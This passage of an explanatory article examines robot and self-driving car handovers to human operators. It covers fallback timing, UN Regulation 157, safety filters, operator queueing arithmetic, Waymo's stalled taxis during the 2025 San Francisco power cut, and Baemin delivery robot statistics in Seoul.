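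The robot's fallback has to cover the remaining time:

time to cover = waiting time + takeover time + time to act − warning time

Suppose an operator is available immediately, takes 3 seconds to gain control and needs 5 more to set the glass down. With a warning of 1.5 seconds, the fallback has to keep the glass safe for 6.5 seconds. If the operator is busy with another robot for a minute first, the fallback has to last 66.5 seconds.

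When the warning is this short, the robot should start its fallback as soon as it raises the alarm, without waiting to see whether the operator responds. If the arm stops immediately and then requests help, the operator has time to look at the scene properly. Otherwise, the arm may drop the glass before the time limit for a response runs out.

Stopping at every alarm wastes time because many alarms are false. In the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts, 95 successful ones set off the alarm. If the arm stops for 30 seconds at each of these false alarms, it loses about 48 minutes in total. That delay is probably acceptable when the arm is handling wine glasses, but perhaps not when it is handling plastic mugs. The arm could lose less time by slowing down first and stopping only if the score stays high.

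### The rule for cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without input from the driver, including what they must do when they need the driver to take over. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When such a system needs the driver, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't take over, it performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", an automatic procedure for reducing the danger in traffic, such as coming to a stop.

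The regulation's original 2021 version did not allow this manoeuvre to start until at least 10 seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure. That is more than three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. Zhang and colleagues also cite two earlier reviews, one of which considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while the other considered 10 seconds adequate.

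In the 10 seconds after a takeover demand, a car at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, travels about 360 metres. The arrangement works only if the car can still drive safely over that distance. That is a reasonable assumption when the demand comes because a motorway exit is approaching, but a robot arm's alarm often means that its policy may be about to fail. The arm then can't safely carry on for 10 seconds, so it needs its fallback before the operator takes over.

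The regulation also differs from most research on robots in what triggers a takeover request. It requires a transition demand for events such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load that has fallen from a truck. The system must also continuously check itself for faults and monitor its sensors' range. The driver could be told which event led to a demand, whereas an uncertainty score of 0.8 doesn't provide a reason. But a novelty score might help with events that nobody thought to list.

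The car must switch off whatever the driver was watching on the built-in screens as soon as it issues a transition demand. A control room could easily do the same with an operator's other windows, but this would not help with a phone in the operator's hand, which seems to be the worse distraction.

### When stopping is unsafe

A robot arm's usual fallback is to hold still, which works well if it is handling a cup that is standing on the table or firmly in the gripper. But a slipping cup will fall while the arm holds still. An arm that freezes while pouring from a kettle will keep pouring, and one that is pressing a box against a shelf may keep pressing. In these cases the robot needs to make a short movement before it stops, such as lowering the cup to the nearest surface, tilting the kettle back or easing the pressure.

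Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for each part of the task and make sure it doesn't depend on whatever has just failed. For example, a policy that is uncertain about the glass shouldn't choose where to put it down, and a fallback that uses the wrist camera won't work if that camera has failed.

Cars have the same difficulty, since a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. The regulation's possible stopping places include the car's own lane, the slowest lane, an emergency lane and the hard shoulder. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the 2023 version added provisions on lane changes and minimum risk manoeuvres. A car can therefore change lanes to reach a better place to stop. An imminent collision calls for a separate emergency manoeuvre, because the car has no time to wait for the driver.

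### Steering back to familiar states

A robot can also try to avoid situations that require an emergency fallback. Seo and colleagues' safety filter checks each action from the robot's policy and replaces any that would lead towards a known danger or towards states where the filter's world model is unreliable. It uses reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which the robot can still avoid a failure.

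In simplified form, each state *s* gets a margin *m*(*s*). The margin is positive if the state is safe and familiar, and negative if it is a failure or if the world model's uncertainty is above a conformal threshold. The value of the state is then

V(s) = min( m(s), max V(s′) )

where *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all the actions the robot could take. A negative value means that the robot will end up in a failure or in unfamiliar territory whatever it does.

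Suppose the uncertainty threshold is 0.5 and the margin is the distance below it. The policy's next action is to reach between two glasses, which would bring the uncertainty to 0.4, a margin of 0.1. But every action from there raises the uncertainty to at least 0.6, so the value of that state is −0.1. If the arm backs away instead, the uncertainty is 0.3 and can stay there, so the value is 0.2. The filter makes the arm back away, although an alarm with the same threshold wouldn't have gone off yet.

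Seo and colleagues report that the filter detected potentially unsafe situations in advance. It can work with any policy. Such a filter suits failures that develop faster than a person can respond, because it acts without waiting for the operator.

The filter does need a familiar state to steer the robot toward. If the arm is already holding an unfamiliar glass, every available action may be above the threshold. A strict filter may also keep a robot away from harmless novelty, such as a shelf with new wallpaper behind it, so the cup never gets put away. This could confuse operators, because an arm that keeps backing away from a shelf looks the same whether the filter is protecting the glass or the policy is stuck. The display should at least show when the filter has replaced an action.

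Engineers also have to decide whether the filter stays on after a handover. The operator often takes over because the situation is new to the robot, and a filter that resists new situations would then interfere with the operator's control. It would make sense to keep the limits for known dangers, such as hitting the table, and switch off the limit on uncertainty.

### One operator and twenty robots

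So far the operator has been free to respond at once, but companies want one person to supervise many robots. If an operator supervises 20 robots and each needs one minute of help twice an hour, the operator spends 40 minutes of every hour helping and has 20 minutes free.

The robots still have to wait sometimes, because their requests don't arrive at regular intervals. If requests come at random and independently, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait in minutes as

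average wait = ρ / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the hour during which the operator is busy.

| Robots | Work per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 min | 15 s |
| 20 | 40 min | 1 min |
| 25 | 50 min | 2.5 min |
| 28 | 56 min | 7 min |

The formula somewhat overstates the waits, because a robot that is already waiting can't make another request, but the trend is still clear. Going from 20 robots to 28 adds 40 per cent to the work but makes the average wait about seven times as long. When an operator looks idle for a third of the time, that free time is keeping the queue short. Even with 20 robots, the average wait is a minute, which is more than 20 times the average takeover time for drivers.

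The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent, which is least likely when the cause is novelty. Robots in a fleet usually run the same policy, trained on the same data, so a scene that is new to one robot is new to the others. If somebody changes the warehouse lighting, all 20 novelty scores may cross their thresholds within seconds. The last robot then waits 19 minutes, and the average wait is 9.5 minutes. A conformal threshold doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit how many alarms arrive together.

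Getting the last robot's wait down to one minute by hiring more people would take ten operators, each with four minutes of work in a normal hour. It is far cheaper to recognise that the 20 requests have the same cause and apply one answer to all of them. Bare scores are not enough for this, because 20 scores of 0.8 could have 20 different causes. An explanation such as "unusual lighting", repeated across all 20 requests, would suggest a shared cause.

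### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Requests rose sharply and created a backlog, and some answers came late enough to add to the congestion.

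*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Stopping may have protected the passengers at that moment, but it blocked everyone else. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over and park, which is a better fallback if the road has room.

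Some of the stopped taxis were also blocking other taxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Certain cars then have to move before others can, which is hard to arrange if remote assistance treats each car separately. In the example with 20 robots, suppose the robot at the front of a blocked corridor is last in the queue. The operator could answer the other 19 requests, and still no robot would move for 19 minutes.

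Waymo gives neither the number of requests nor the waiting times, so nobody outside the company can check how closely the backlog matches the simple calculation. But the requests clearly had a shared cause, and Waymo's main remedy is to address it for the whole fleet at once. It has begun to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. The company also says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars and is now adapting them to its present size. Fewer requests shorten the queue but also give people fewer chances to catch mistakes, so the change is an improvement only if the cars handle dark traffic lights well.

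Waymo doesn't mention an uncertainty score in its account. The cars sent requests only "occasionally", so something besides the dark traffic light must have influenced when they did so, but it could have been a score, a fixed rule about traffic at the junction or something else. The case is good evidence about queues and shared causes, but it provides no evidence about how well uncertainty scores work for deciding when to ask.

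### Delivery robots in Seoul

The figures from Seoul are more encouraging. Woowa Brothers, which runs the food delivery platform Baemin, has more than 20 delivery robots in the Gangnam district. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that one remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start in February 2025. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (ETNews, 2026) adds that one operator could oversee ten robots by April 2026 and that the robots have driven over 40,000 km. Both articles repeat the company's own announcement, so they aren't independent evidence.

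The company attributes the improvement to operators no longer having to watch every robot continuously. The system now gives them a specific task when a robot needs help. Interventions per delivery also fell to about an eighth of their original level. Since each operator now handles roughly eight times as many robots, each would still make about as many interventions as before, if each robot makes as many deliveries per hour. Watching the robots between interventions probably took much of the operators' time before the change.

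The 99.2 per cent in the headline is a share of the distance, not of the journeys. An operator could have to help on every 2 km delivery, for 16 metres each time, and the figure would be the same. It also excludes the time a robot spends standing still and waiting for an answer, since this adds no distance.

The robots drive about 7,000 km a month, and people help with roughly 56 km of that. If the robots work 14 hours a day for 30 days, that is about 133 metres per hour for the whole fleet, or less than two minutes of driving at walking pace. The operator's workload must be higher, because it includes looking at the scene and responding to robots that have stopped. Woowa Brothers would have to publish the number and length of the requests to show whether the workload is closer to two minutes an hour or to 40.

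Monthly averages also reveal little about the worst hour. In a Korean interview by 전 (2026), *"2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다"*, the head of the company's robotics laboratory says that his team is still working to make the robots drive reliably in bad weather. He also wants them to take over deliveries when the weather is too bad for human riders. Heavy rain or snow would affect all the robots at once, so demand for deliveries and requests for help might peak together. One operator may then be far too few for 20 robots, even if that ratio is more than enough in dry weather.

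Neither the announcement, as Lee and ETNews report it, nor the interview explains what triggers a robot's request for help. It could be an uncertainty score or a simple timer that detects when a robot has stopped moving. To find out whether a score would work better than the existing trigger, the company could record both for a few months without showing the score to anyone, then count how many requests the score would have triggered earlier and how many it would have triggered unnecessarily.
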